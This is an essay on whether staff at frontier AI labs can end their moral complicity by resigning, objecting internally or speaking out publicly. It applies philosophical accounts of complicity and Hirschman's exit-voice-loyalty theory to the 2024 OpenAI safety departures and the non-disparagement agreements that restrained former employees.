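# Whether AI lab employees can end their complicity by resigning, dissenting or warning the public

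## What complicity is and what it would take to end it

Complicity is moral responsibility for a wrong that other people commit. A person becomes complicit by knowingly contributing to the wrong or taking part in it, as a getaway driver does in a robbery. Criminal law has long treated such people as accomplices. Philosophers have extended the idea to large organisations, where each member may contribute only a little to an enormous harm.

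The idea of complicity is now relevant to the staff of frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of them believe that their employer is exposing everyone to an unjustifiable danger. Since 2024 some of these employees have resigned, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit, and others have objected internally or warned the public, which he called voice. Others stay because they hope to steer the company. Whether any of these choices ends a person's complicity depends on what complicity is, and philosophers disagree about that.

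A hypothetical engineer has spent three years improving training methods at a frontier lab. Part of her pay is equity in the company, some of which has vested, meaning she has already earned it. In the past few months she has come to believe that the lab imposes an unjustified risk on everyone. In her view, this is wrong even if no catastrophe follows. Someone who points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a stranger and pulls the trigger wrongs the stranger even if the gun does not fire.

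The engineer may be mistaken. Many of her colleagues think their work makes the arrival of powerful AI safer than it would otherwise be, and some think the best place to do safety research is inside a lab. A commenter in the online discussion *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* pointed out that each researcher at a lab has far more computing power than is usual elsewhere, and so can run both more small experiments and bigger ones. If her colleagues are right that the lab's work is justified, she has no wrongdoing to be complicit in and nothing to make up for. The question of what she must do therefore arises only if the lab really is imposing an unjustified risk.

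### Taking part without making a difference

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz built his account of complicity around the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. About 1,000 aircraft with some 8,000 crewmen set off a firestorm that killed perhaps 35,000 civilians and, on Kutz's reading, did nothing to bring victory closer. The blog post *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, written after a talk he gave, points out that the same number of people would have died if 999 bombers had flown. Each crewman can truthfully say that he made no difference, so if people are responsible only for the differences they make, nobody is responsible for the deaths at Dresden.

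Two common-sense principles lead to that result. Under the Individual Difference Principle, a person is accountable for a harm only if something she did made a difference to whether it occurred. Under the Control Principle, she is accountable only for events she has control over. Kutz opposes both with a Complicity Principle, which Pauer-Studer (2018) quotes in full in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*. Under this principle, a person is accountable for what others do when she intentionally participates in their wrong, and for what they do together "independently of the actual difference I make".

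The key phrase, "intentionally participates", refers to what Kutz calls participatory intention, which is an individual's intention to do her part in something that a group does together. One friend buys wine, another buys cheese, and each purchase makes sense as part of a picnic. The crewman likewise flies his mission as part of a raid. In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book on complicity, Kutz (2000) holds that anyone with such an intention is accountable in some form, but that the form depends on her relation to the other participants and the victims.

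Employees often describe their jobs in ways that would keep them below the threshold. Kutz gives two examples similar to the engineer at the lab. In the first, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines. Kutz counts him as a participant, even if he dislikes the company's aims, because he keeps working with it. In the second, Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings in a university laboratory funded by the US Defense Department, says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that nobody can make sense of her work there without mentioning the department's goals, and that she could not sustain the disclaimer psychologically. Pauer-Studer finds the psychological claim too optimistic, since some people rationalise so well that they feel no strain.

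### Contributing through someone else

John Gardner, a legal philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that complicity requires a causal contribution. On his account, the person who commits a wrong and the person who helps both change the world, and the helper does so by affecting what the wrongdoer does. Someone who hires a killer, for example, causes the death through the killer. Offering encouragement or tools that have no effect on what the wrongdoer does may be wrong in some other way, but it does not make someone an accomplice.

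This seems to give the engineer an excuse. The arms trafficker Viktor Bout, who sold weapons to both sides of Angola's civil war, used it after his conviction: "If I didn't do it, someone else would." Stewart (2012), in *Overdetermined Atrocities*, sees such remarks as reflecting a moral problem that runs through modern mass crimes. For an employee, what matters is replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work if she left. A frontier lab can usually find another able engineer, so her replaceability may be high.

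When eight soldiers in a firing squad shoot a prisoner at the same moment, several of the shots are each enough to kill him, which lawyers call overdetermination. In pre-emption, one person does the deed while a substitute stands ready but never acts. A replaceable engineer's case is mostly pre-emption, because she wrote the code and the person who might have written it in her place did not. Stewart warns that the moral importance of this distinction is harder to defend than it looks. Still, the distinction shows that "I did not do it" does not follow from "someone else would have done it".

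Gardner has a further, more damaging answer to the arms dealer. The dealer adds his own sales to the world and removes those a competitor would have made, but the two do not cancel out, because he answers for his own acts in a way he does not answer for a competitor's. He may cite the competitor's sales as a justification only if he dealt in order to prevent them. By the same demanding test, the engineer can say "a less careful person would have had my job" only if keeping such a person out was among her actual reasons. If she stayed for the salary and thought of the argument afterwards, it does not help her.

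Replying to Gardner, Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, objects that replacing one version of a crime with another is not enough to show that someone contributed to it. Someone who hands a murderer a red shirt to wear instead of a green one also changes the crime, but contributes nothing to the killing. For Kutz, it is enough that the help could have made a difference. He relies on an old Alabama case in which a judge named Tally sent a telegram to stop a warning from reaching a man whom Tally's brothers-in-law meant to kill. The court held that such aid brings guilt even if nobody can show that the victim would have used the warning to escape. Kutz's main target is the US government lawyers who wrote memoranda clearing the way for the torture of detainees after 2001. He holds them complicit even though the abuse would probably have gone ahead without them.

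The two positions are closer than they sound. Gardner thinks a helper can be complicit even if the wrong would have succeeded without her, and Kutz still requires that the help be of a kind that could have contributed to the wrong. They disagree about help that had no effect. If the lab had thrown away everything the engineer produced in three years, Gardner would call her work a failed attempt at assistance. Kutz would still call her complicit, because she did her part in the project and her work was of a kind that could have served it.

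### Degrees of complicity

Both men are mainly concerned with whether a person is complicit at all. Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin are more interested in how complicit she is. Their *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) begins with a low threshold. A person is complicit if her contribution is neither involuntary nor accidental, and if she knows, or culpably fails to know, that she is contributing to an act and that the act is wrong. She need not share the wrongdoer's aims or join in. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. Lepora and Goodin criticise Kutz for confusing contributing with joining in. Crossing the threshold gives a person "a case to answer", and she may turn out to have a complete answer.

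Blame then depends on four things: how bad the principal wrong is, how responsible the person is for her contribution, how large the contribution is, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes the relation as a formula:

Blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

Here R is responsibility, B the badness of the wrong, C the contribution and S the shared purpose. R depends on voluntariness and knowledge, and if either is wholly missing, R is zero and there is no blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but deserves no blame for it. A person who does not share the wrongdoer's purpose (S = 0) can still deserve a great deal of blame, because the product of R, B and C remains. Since badness multiplies contribution, a small part in a very large wrong can be more blameworthy than a large part in a small one. With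 invented numbers, a one per cent contribution to a wrong of badness 1,000 scores 10, and a fifty per cent contribution to a wrong of badness 10 scores 5. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the structure explains why an engineer who fears a global catastrophe should not be much reassured by being one of several thousand employees.

Lepora and Goodin break the contribution down further. An act is essential if the wrong could not happen without it, and potentially essential if the wrong requires it only in some of the ways events might go. A back-up assassin's shot, for example, is needed only if the first gun jams. How central an act is depends on the probability of the routes on which it is necessary. If the lab has several ways of reaching its next model, and there is a one-in-five chance that it takes one requiring the engineer's methods, her centrality is one fifth. The easier it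 is for the lab to hire someone equally able, the fewer routes need her and the smaller C becomes, though her knowledge, freedom and purposes stay the same.

Other relevant factors are proximity to the harm, whether the act locks in what follows, and the person's role in planning. If one scientist helps plan a nuclear bomb and another does technical work on it to specification for pay, both are complicit, but in very different roles. Our engineer's role is probably somewhere between theirs, since people who improve training methods often have some say in what to try next.

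She is free to leave, since losing her equity would be far from being forced to stay. Whether she can be blamed for what she didn't know is harder to judge. For most of her three years at the lab, she did not think it was doing wrong. Lepora and Goodin excuse ignorance only if the person could not have found out, or could not reasonably have been expected to spend the time and effort to do so. An engineer at a frontier lab works among people who argue about catastrophic risk, so she may have been culpable for her earlier confidence. If she was not, her blame begins a few months ago, although her contribution began three years ago.

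None of this settles whether she acts wrongly all things considered. Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing to wrongdoing always counts against an act but can be outweighed. Hugo Slim's review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting more than 1,700 Jews.

### The engineer, the cook and the safety researcher

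Two other people at the same lab help to distinguish the accounts. One cooks lunch for the staff, and the other does safety research, studying how to make models behave as their developers intend.

| | Kutz | Gardner | Lepora and Goodin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Complicit, however replaceable | Complicit if her methods helped the lab | Complicit, and more to blame since she changed her mind |
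| Cook | Doubtful; thin at most | Next to nothing | Nothing to answer for without knowledge; little with it |
| Safety researcher | Complicit even if her work lowers the risk | Depends on what her work does to the risk | A case to answer, and possibly a good answer |

The cook is a hard case for Kutz. Miriam's excuse failed because her research made no sense apart from the funder's project, but the cook could prepare the same lunch in a bank. Yet Kutz also holds that the way employees understand their own work contradicts their disavowal of the company's actions, and on the blog's account of his view, the ground staff behind the Dresden raid share the crews' lasting moral connection to it. Perhaps the cook is very weakly accountable. Lepora and Goodin handle the case more cleanly. Nobody expects a cook to study the control of advanced AI, so the cook is not responsible unless they share the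 engineer's beliefs. If they do, they have a case to answer, and the answer is that making lunch is neither central nor close to the harm.

The disagreement is deepest over the safety researcher. Kutz's reasoning about Miriam applies to her almost word for word. Her personal aims are good, but her job exists because the lab is building the models, so if the lab's project is wrong, she takes part in it. On Gardner's view, her complicity depends on what her research does. If it only reduces the danger, it is hard to see how she contributes to imposing it. If it also makes the models more capable or easier to sell, she does contribute. Critics of the labs expect the latter. The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* credits Anthropic and DeepMind with landmark safety research, then argues that a lab will use such work to advance capabilities wherever it can. A reader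 replied to another post, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, by asking whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety. These factual disputes decide whether she is complicit on a causal account, but not on Kutz's.

Pauer-Studer offers another test for people whose job is to correct wrongdoing inside their own organisation. Her case is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge who prosecuted corruption and murder in the concentration camps at some personal risk and saw himself as a servant of justice. She judges him complicit because the SS courts made justice impossible, so he could not coherently claim to serve it. Nothing at an AI company compares with those crimes, but the same test can be applied there. A safety researcher can say she makes AI safe only if the lab lets her work have that effect, for instance by delaying a release when her results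 are bad. If it never would, she cannot coherently describe her job that way, however sincere she is. Pauer-Studer allows that people may stay and work against the organisation, though she thinks their integrity is still open to question.

### Stopping, answering and preventing

Taken together, the accounts imply that to discharge her complicity, the engineer must stop contributing, answer for what she has already contributed, and meet any duty she has to help prevent the harm.

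The simplest step is for an employee to stop the work that makes her complicit, since she remains complicit for as long as she does it. But stopping only ends new contributions. The lab keeps her training methods after she leaves, and if later models build on them, her past work continues to have effects that she cannot take back.

Answering for complicity concerns work already done. Kutz mentions responses that range from hanging one's head to committing oneself to do better. For the Dresden crews, the *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* post lists regret, memory, confession and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with post-war Germany. Leaving does not replace these responses. In Reagle's example, someone who helps plan a heist and then backs out is not a principal in the robbery, but remains a full partner in the conspiracy and a contributor to what the others did. Gardner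 treats profiting from a wrong as arguably a wrong of its own, distinct from helping to bring it about. If the engineer keeps vested shares whose value rises with the lab's success, she may have to answer for that too.

The duty to help prevent the harm concerns what other people will do. Gardner thinks that merely failing to prevent a wrong can make someone an accomplice, but he limits this by how well placed she is to prevent it, which depends partly on how much she knows and on her relation to the wrongdoer. An engineer with three years inside a frontier lab is better placed than almost any outsider. Philosophers of whistleblowing disagree about where such duties come from. Jing explains in *Speaking Truth to Power* that Michael Davis derives a duty to disclose from the insider's own complicity, while Richard De George derives it from the harm that disclosure would prevent.

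One act can meet one of these requirements and miss the others. If the engineer resigns and takes a job outside AI, she stops contributing, but she has not answered for three years of work, and the lab trains its next model without her. If she stays and warns the public, she may help prevent the harm, but her work continues to add to it. If she apologizes sincerely and returns to the same job, she answers for the past but changes nothing else.

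How much each part weighs depends on the account. For Kutz, an engineer's resignation matters even if the lab replaces her the same day, because she is no longer taking part. If only the difference she makes matters, a fully replaceable engineer achieves almost nothing by leaving, and nearly everything depends on whether she helps prevent the harm. Resigning may free her to speak, but it can also make prevention harder because she loses access to information and to the people who decide. Since nobody can have a duty to do what she cannot do, an engineer who gives up her means of preventing the harm reduces her duty to prevent it without fulfilling it.

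## Hirschman's account of exit, voice and loyalty

Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* sets out a theory of how firms, organisations and states get worse and what makes them recover. The choice between resigning and staying to object is a special case of that theory.

Hirschman thought that people who are unhappy with an organisation can do two things about it. Exit is leaving, as when a customer switches brands, a worker resigns or a citizen emigrates. Voice is any attempt to change the organisation rather than leave it, whether by a quiet word with a manager or a street protest. Economists had mostly studied exit. Milton Friedman, for example, wanted to give parents vouchers so that they could express their views about a school by moving their children to another one. Hirschman remarked that someone with less training in economics might naively think that "the direct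 way of expressing views is to express them".

Exit gives an organization less information than voice does. A teaching note from Tufts University, *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, gives the example of a member who may have left because of a complaint or may just have moved to another town. Hirschman (1980), in a follow-up essay also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, argued that the detail voice provides matters most when suppliers don't yet know how to do their work well. One of his examples was day care for small children, where demand grew before there were clear standards of quality. Providers had to learn on the job, and they learned very little from parents who silently took their children away. Advanced AI is a similar case, since companies are building it before anyone knows how to make it reliably safe. When an engineer leaves a lab without explaining why, the lab loses most of what it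 could have learned from her.

### How easy exit drains voice

Hirschman's theory grew out of a puzzle about the Nigerian railways. Trucks had taken much of their traffic, even peanuts that had to travel some 800 miles from the north to the ports and should have been ideal freight for a train. The railways did not improve, though such competition should have forced them to. The customers who switched were the ones who would otherwise have complained the loudest, and managers hardly felt the missing revenue because public money covered the losses.

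Hirschman's explanation was that a rise in price and a fall in quality drive away different people. When the price goes up, the first to leave are those who barely thought the product worth buying. A fall in quality may first drive away those who valued the product most, because they mind the decline most. Suppose that an easy-going parent would put up with a $20 rise in school fees before leaving, and a demanding parent with a $40 rise. If the fees go up by $30, only the easy-going parent leaves. Now suppose instead that the teaching gets worse, which the easy-going parent minds as much as a $10 rise and the demanding parent as much as a $50 rise. This time only the demanding parent leaves, and the school loses the person most likely to have organised the others. Hirschman expected this wherever a better but more expensive alternative was available, such as a private school.

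Some evidence supports the mechanism. Hirschman cites a study of rural Italy in the decade before the First World War, which found that the socialist vote and labour militancy were higher in provinces with less emigration. The study traced the difference to land tenure and the organisation of farming, so the figures do not isolate the effect of emigration. He also cites a 1966 survey in Columbus, Ohio, in which Black residents were more likely than white residents of similar status, living in similar areas, to use voice in response to neighbourhood problems. Segregated housing gave them fewer places to move to.

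At a frontier lab, the employee who worries most about catastrophic risk is in the position of the demanding parent. If the lab becomes less careful, she has the strongest reason to leave, and she probably has other job offers. Once she and others like her have left, the remaining staff are less worried on average, and fewer of them will object to the next decision.

Managers may not mind when dissenters resign. Hirschman (1978) suggested in *Exit, Voice, and the State* that when people leave a small stateless society after a dispute, those who remain are probably just glad to see them go. He thought Fidel Castro let hundreds of thousands of Cubans emigrate for a similar reason. Castro wanted very little dissent without an all-powerful secret police, and letting opponents leave made that possible.

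### Why the threat of exit strengthens voice

Hirschman held that the chance to leave makes people less willing to use voice, but makes voice more effective when they do use it, because a manager has more reason to listen to someone who might go. The most influential member is therefore one who could leave but has not yet.

The political scientists William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder turned this into a formal game in 2017, about citizens and governments. Translated to a lab, it has two conditions. Let V be what the change she wants is worth to the engineer, and E what leaving would cost her. Let L be what the lab would lose if she left, and K what making the change would cost it. Her threat can work only if

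V > E and L > K

If V is smaller than E, she would not carry out her threat to leave. If L is smaller than K, the lab would rather lose her. When V is larger than E and L is larger than K, she may not even need to complain. One example is the Wallenberg family, which controlled 40 per cent of the Swedish stock market. Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low because they knew the family could take its money abroad.

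The second condition is a problem for anyone who is easy to replace, because replaceability makes L small. If delaying a model by six months would cost a lab $500 million, hardly any single engineer would be worth that much to it, though two hundred engineers leaving in the same week might be. Replaceability affects how much someone contributes to a wrong, as the previous section discussed, and it also limits how much she can do to stop it.

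### Loyalty and the point where it breaks

Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is the attachment that keeps a member in an organisation when she would otherwise leave. Hirschman thought a loyal member expects that someone, perhaps herself, can put things right. Even "our country, right or wrong", he pointed out, would make no sense to someone who expected the country to go on doing wrong forever. Loyalty gives the organisation time to recover, much as a protective tariff gives an industry time to become efficient.

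Hirschman drew the behaviour of a loyal member as a curve. The horizontal axis measures how far the organisation has moved away from what she wants, and the vertical axis measures how much effective voice she uses. Suppose the engineer's disagreement with her lab is scored from 0 to 10. At 2, she starts raising concerns with her manager. At 4, an equally worried colleague who feels no attachment to the lab takes another job. The engineer stays, and because she has given up the easy way to end her discontent, she objects harder and the curve steepens. At 6, she threatens to resign unless something changes, and the curve jumps. At 8, her loyalty breaks and she leaves.

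The distance from 4 to 8 shows how strongly loyalty holds her. Her voice is strongest between 6 and 8, when she is still inside and her employer knows she may leave. A loyal person who never threatens to leave can be unhappy for years and have little effect. Hirschman also described members who don't notice the decline. Their loyalty keeps them in place but produces no voice, because they see nothing to complain about.

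Organisations can shift these points by making it hard to join or leave. People who have endured or given up a lot to join a group dislike admitting that they joined a bad one. In a 1959 experiment by the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, women who had to read embarrassing material aloud to get into a discussion group rated a deliberately dull discussion more highly than women who got in easily. Difficult entry can therefore delay voice. Hirschman expected the effect to reverse once the decline became too obvious to deny, because members who had sacrificed a lot to join would then fight to make the organisation worth it. If the engineer gave up an academic career and moved across the world to join the lab, she may notice nothing wrong until 5 and then object more fiercely than her colleagues. The reversal was a hypothesis, and the book includes a design for an experiment to test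 it.

A heavy penalty for leaving mainly discourages the threat to leave. If an organisation punishes people for leaving, they may fear that it will also punish them for saying they might leave, so they keep quiet. The engineer's threat moves from 6 towards 8, or never comes, and the lab has no warning before she resigns. OpenAI's former exit agreements imposed this kind of penalty by putting departing employees' vested equity at risk if they would not promise to refrain from criticism, though it fell on those who wanted to speak after leaving.

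Hirschman thought that people can still speak up when leaving is very hard. Most people are born into their family and nation, so they have no sacrifice to justify and can notice problems early. Since leaving is almost unthinkable, they complain. Gangs and totalitarian parties make both joining and leaving hard, and he suspected that this was why they had proved less durable than families and nations.

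### Public evils

In the cases so far, leaving at least solves the problem for the person who leaves. Someone who dislikes a brand of toothpaste buys another, and the first brand's decline no longer affects her. But organisations also produce public goods, such as national defence, which reach everyone whether or not they want them. Hirschman called the harmful counterpart a public evil. An official who resigns over a disastrous foreign policy stops being a producer of it, but she remains a consumer because she still lives in the country that carries it out.

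The engineer is in this position. If her lab is exposing everyone to an unjustified risk, she will still be exposed to it after she resigns, as will people who have never heard of the lab. The distinction between producing and consuming also fits two of the three parts of discharging complicity. Resigning ends her contribution because she stops producing the risk, but she and everyone else continue to consume it, so a duty to help prevent the harm may remain after she leaves.

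Public evils also change what makes a threat to leave credible. In the game played by the Wallenbergs, the threat is credible because leaving lets them escape the tax. Leaving does not protect the engineer from the risk, so the risk by itself would give a purely self-interested engineer no reason to leave. If her threat is credible, it is because she refuses to take part in something she believes is wrong, and a raise does not answer that objection.

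Hirschman thought that a member who cannot escape an organisation's harm by leaving has a real choice only between voice from within (objecting as a member) and voice from without (leaving to oppose the organisation publicly). She must judge when she would do more good outside than inside. Resigning quietly makes little sense, because she gives up her influence and still doesn't escape the harm. In Hirschman's view, the proper way to leave an organisation that produces a public evil is to resign in protest and keep fighting.

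Hirschman made a stronger case for voice in the follow-up essay. His book had treated voice as something that takes time, effort and sometimes money, so people try to leave it to others. The protests after the American invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings in 1970 changed his mind. He now argued that when people care about the public interest, taking part can be rewarding in itself, as the nearest available substitute for getting what they want. He concluded that customers would respond with exit if a company's food tasted worse, and with voice if it became a health hazard.

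Hirschman's evidence was the behaviour of American universities as shareholders. The usual rule on Wall Street was that investors who disliked a company's management should sell. When campaigners raised concerns about pollution and racial discrimination, universities generally kept their shares and tried to change company policy. *The Ethical Investor*, a 1971 book that came out of discussions at Yale, recommended selling only after other attempts to change a company had failed, and warned that efforts to cleanse a portfolio can involve "illusions about moral purity".

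This objection applies to an employee who resigns only to keep her hands clean, but less strongly than to an investor. When a university sells its shares, someone else buys them and the company loses nothing directly. When an engineer resigns, the lab has to replace her, and her own work there stops, though that may not settle everything.

### "The worse it gets the less can I afford to leave"

Ordinarily, the worse an organisation becomes, the stronger the reason to leave it, but with public evils this reasoning can reverse. An official who believes that her presence holds back a dangerous policy feels more needed with every step towards disaster, and the longer she has stayed, the harder it becomes to leave. Hirschman put the thought as "the worse it gets the less can I afford to leave", and he considered it, in most cases, an excuse for opportunism that gives people a noble reason to keep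 jobs they like.

Hirschman grudgingly made an exception for organisations that can inflict public evils "of truly ultimate proportions", where the reasoning for staying can serve an important purpose. Writing in 1970, he had the most powerful states in mind. The more dangerous their course, he argued, the more the world needs some enlightened officials who are spineless enough to stay, so that they are still inside and influential when the crisis comes. But such loyalty is useful only if it turns into voice at the decisive moment.

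Many people regard the catastrophic misuse or loss of control of advanced AI as an evil on that scale, so an employee who holds this view can claim the exception in good faith. Whether she meets its condition is harder to tell, because each time she lets something pass, she can say that the decisive moment is still to come. If she really intends to speak at that moment, she should be able to say in advance what it would look like, for instance the release of a model that had failed a specified safety test. Otherwise, she could use the same argument to justify staying indefinitely, whatever the lab did.

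Gardner's test for the arms dealer's excuse applies here too. An employee cannot justify staying for the past three years by her future influence if that influence was not among her reasons for staying. Employees of today's labs make the argument from future influence in several forms, but anyone who makes it needs to explain how people with good intentions fail to speak when the time comes.

### The domesticated dissenter

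In the chapter on American practice, Hirschman asked why so few senior officials had resigned in protest over the Vietnam War. He drew on *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968), an article by James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who had worked at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. Thomson wrote that there were doubters in the government, but their colleagues neutralised them by making them feel at home, which he called the domestication of dissenters. This suited both the dissenters, who wanted to stay in government, and everyone else, who wanted a clear conscience.

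The most important case was George Ball, the Under Secretary of State. Once Ball began to express doubts, the others encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam, and they periodically asked him to speak his piece as the war escalated. Thomson assumed that Ball felt good because he had fought for what was right. The others felt good too, because they had given the case against escalation a full hearing. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he had drawn considerable dignity from being called his boss's "favorite dove".

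Hirschman explained why an official dissenter has so little influence. Once everyone knows his role, they can predict what he will say and discount it beforehand. By accepting a place on the team, he also gives up his strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest.

Thomson also described an "effectiveness" trap. An official's most valuable asset is a reputation for being effective, and he protects it by choosing his battles, which usually means giving way now to keep his influence for later. Even men whose wealth and fame were secure kept quiet for fear of losing their connection with power. A British minister who resigns can return to the back benches of Parliament, but an American official has no such position to return to, so he can easily reason that he can prevent a few bad things by staying.

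Some officials who doubted the Vietnam policy ended up promoting it because their superiors thought they could best soothe critics outside the government. One of Thomson's senior colleagues, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three-quarters of his time on public relations, drafting replies to important critics and receiving delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics. Thomson had to prepare the White House pamphlet *Why Vietnam* and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

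This matters for complicity as well as influence. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, blame rises with the size of a person's contribution, and a dissenter's known doubts can contribute to a policy by making it look more carefully considered than it is. A safety researcher could be in the same position if her lab cited her presence to reassure regulators or recruits while overruling her on every release.

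Thomson's account is one insider's recollection, and it cannot show what would have happened if the doubters had resigned. He conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left before the autumn of 1966. But domestication makes Hirschman's exception harder to meet. An official who stays to speak at the decisive moment needs others to take that objection more seriously than the earlier ones, but after years of hearing the official dissent, they have learned to take it less seriously.

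### Silence and other objections

The political philosopher Brian Barry (1974), in *Review Article*, went through the book's internal logic in detail. He objected that Hirschman made exit and voice look like alternatives when a member really faces two separate decisions, whether to leave and whether to speak. For an employee at a lab, that gives four possibilities:

| | Speaks | Says nothing |
|---|---|---|
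| **Stays** | Objects from inside | Carries on working |
| **Leaves** | Opposes the lab publicly | Resigns quietly |

Hirschman's account covers people who leave and speak out, which he calls "voice from without". He says less about people who stay and keep silent. In his scheme, unhappy members who don't leave tend to speak up, but people in large organisations often do neither.

How hard it is to leave may explain why. When nobody can leave, people have a strong reason to organise. If a dictator raises the price of water fivefold, citizens cannot go without it, so they are more likely to protest together, and even a small protest can warn the government that it has gone too far. When leaving is very easy, a threat to go is credible. In between, people are neither trapped enough to organise nor free enough to make that threat credible. An engineer waiting for her next block of shares to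 vest may be in this middle position, unwilling to give up a good job lightly but too comfortable to fight. If so, making it slightly easier to leave would not necessarily lead to more resignations or objections.

The same possibility counts against the formal game, in which members who cannot leave have no power. Members can use voice to make threats, but they can also use it to tell managers something they didn't know or to show that many people share a concern. A lab's leaders may well know less about a particular danger than the engineer who works on it, and then her objection can change their minds even if she doesn't intend to resign.

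Barry's other main target was loyalty, which he dismissed as an "ad hoc equation-filler". Hirschman can say that a member who stays was loyal and that the loyalty of one who leaves ran out, so the idea explains neither outcome. The political scientists Keith Dowding and Peter John tried to fix this by treating loyalty as a form of social investment, which researchers can look for before a person decides whether to leave. They also separated private voice, a complaint about one's own case, from collective voice, and tested their version on a five-year panel study of British citizens. Simmons, in *Book Review*, judged it a successful extension of the original model. Their subjects were users of public services, so the study does not show how employees behave, but their definition of loyalty also works for the engineer, because her investment in her colleagues and her reputation at the lab exists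 whether or not she resigns.

### Recovery and blame

Hirschman wanted to know which mixture of exit and voice helps an organisation to recover. The organisation needs enough of both to learn that something is wrong, but not so much that it collapses. By that standard, a member who stays and persuades a failing firm to reform has done well, regardless of what she helped it do in the meantime.

The standard also assumes that the organisation used to be better, or at least could be good. If the engineer thinks that her lab was once careful and has since cut corners, the theory fits her situation, and she can try to restore what the lab has lost. If she thinks that nobody should be building such systems at all, she doesn't want the lab to recover, because a better-run lab might reach the dangerous point sooner. She can still use voice to try to stop the project, but an organisation is much less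 likely to accept advice to give up its main purpose than advice on how to pursue it better.

Hirschman's theory also leaves open whether the employee is to blame. He compares voice from inside an organization with voice from outside mainly by their effects, and mentions only in passing that a person who has left may be more at peace with herself. Kutz's Dresden crewman could ask which choice would do more to shorten the war and still not know what he owes for the raid he flew on. The *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* teaching note adds complicity to the framework. It holds that people who leave a group no longer have to be complicit in its actions, while staying in one that is too unjust makes them complicit. This is too simple by the accounts in the previous section, because it leaves out what people did before they left and treats membership itself as the wrong.

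Hirschman knew from his own life that leaving does not always bring peace of mind. He left Berlin in 1933, and in the preface to the German translation of his book he wrote of his guilt at having left so many other Jews behind. He felt this guilt even though none of the accounts of complicity would hold him responsible for their persecution, since he had contributed nothing to it.

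## The 2024 OpenAI departures and the agreements that restrained criticism

In 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had for years made it very expensive for staff to resign in protest and go on opposing the company from outside, as Hirschman recommended. To keep the equity they had already earned, departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company and never to reveal that promise. The arrangement became known after Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the company, refused to sign the agreement.

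### Who left and what they said

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI promised them 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. That November the board, including Sutskever, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid". Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

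William Saunders resigned on 15 February, the first member of the team to leave in 2024. He announced it on an online forum, describing some of his work but giving no reasons, and when someone asked why he had quit, he answered "no comment". Readers could not tell whether he had no complaint, was being discreet or had signed an agreement restricting what he could say. In an interview that July, he said he had wondered whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo programme or the Titanic, and had not wanted to end up working for the Titanic.

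Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI since 2022. He left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May without criticising anyone, and said he was confident that OpenAI would develop AGI safely and to people's benefit. Leike resigned the same week and criticised the company publicly, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He wrote on 17 May that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities for some time and had reached a breaking point, because "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also asked his remaining colleagues to change the culture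 from inside. On the same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold its work into other research. Before the end of the month Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor that was also building advanced AI, so his objection was to the way OpenAI was building it.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* listed seven safety researchers who had left in about six months. In August 2024, Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. Hirschman's theory predicts this pattern, in which those who care most about a decline in quality leave first. But the estimate comes from one former employee and does not show whether the people who stayed became quieter.

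Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's executives and board on how ready the company and the world were for AGI, left in October 2024 for different reasons. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that the company's review of publications had become too restrictive for him, that he wanted to be less biased and to look less biased, and that he had already told the leadership most of what he had to say. He thought that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, but also that working at OpenAI was among the most useful things most people could hope to do. He therefore left without thinking that his colleagues were doing wrong, and on his view he had no complicity to end.

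### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also worked on the Superalignment team, in April 2024, reportedly for leaking information. He and the company disagree about the reason.

In June, Aschenbrenner gave his account of his dismissal to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and the company gave him a formal warning for it. He said that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him the memo was a major reason. By his account, the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about preparing for AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after checking it for sensitive information.

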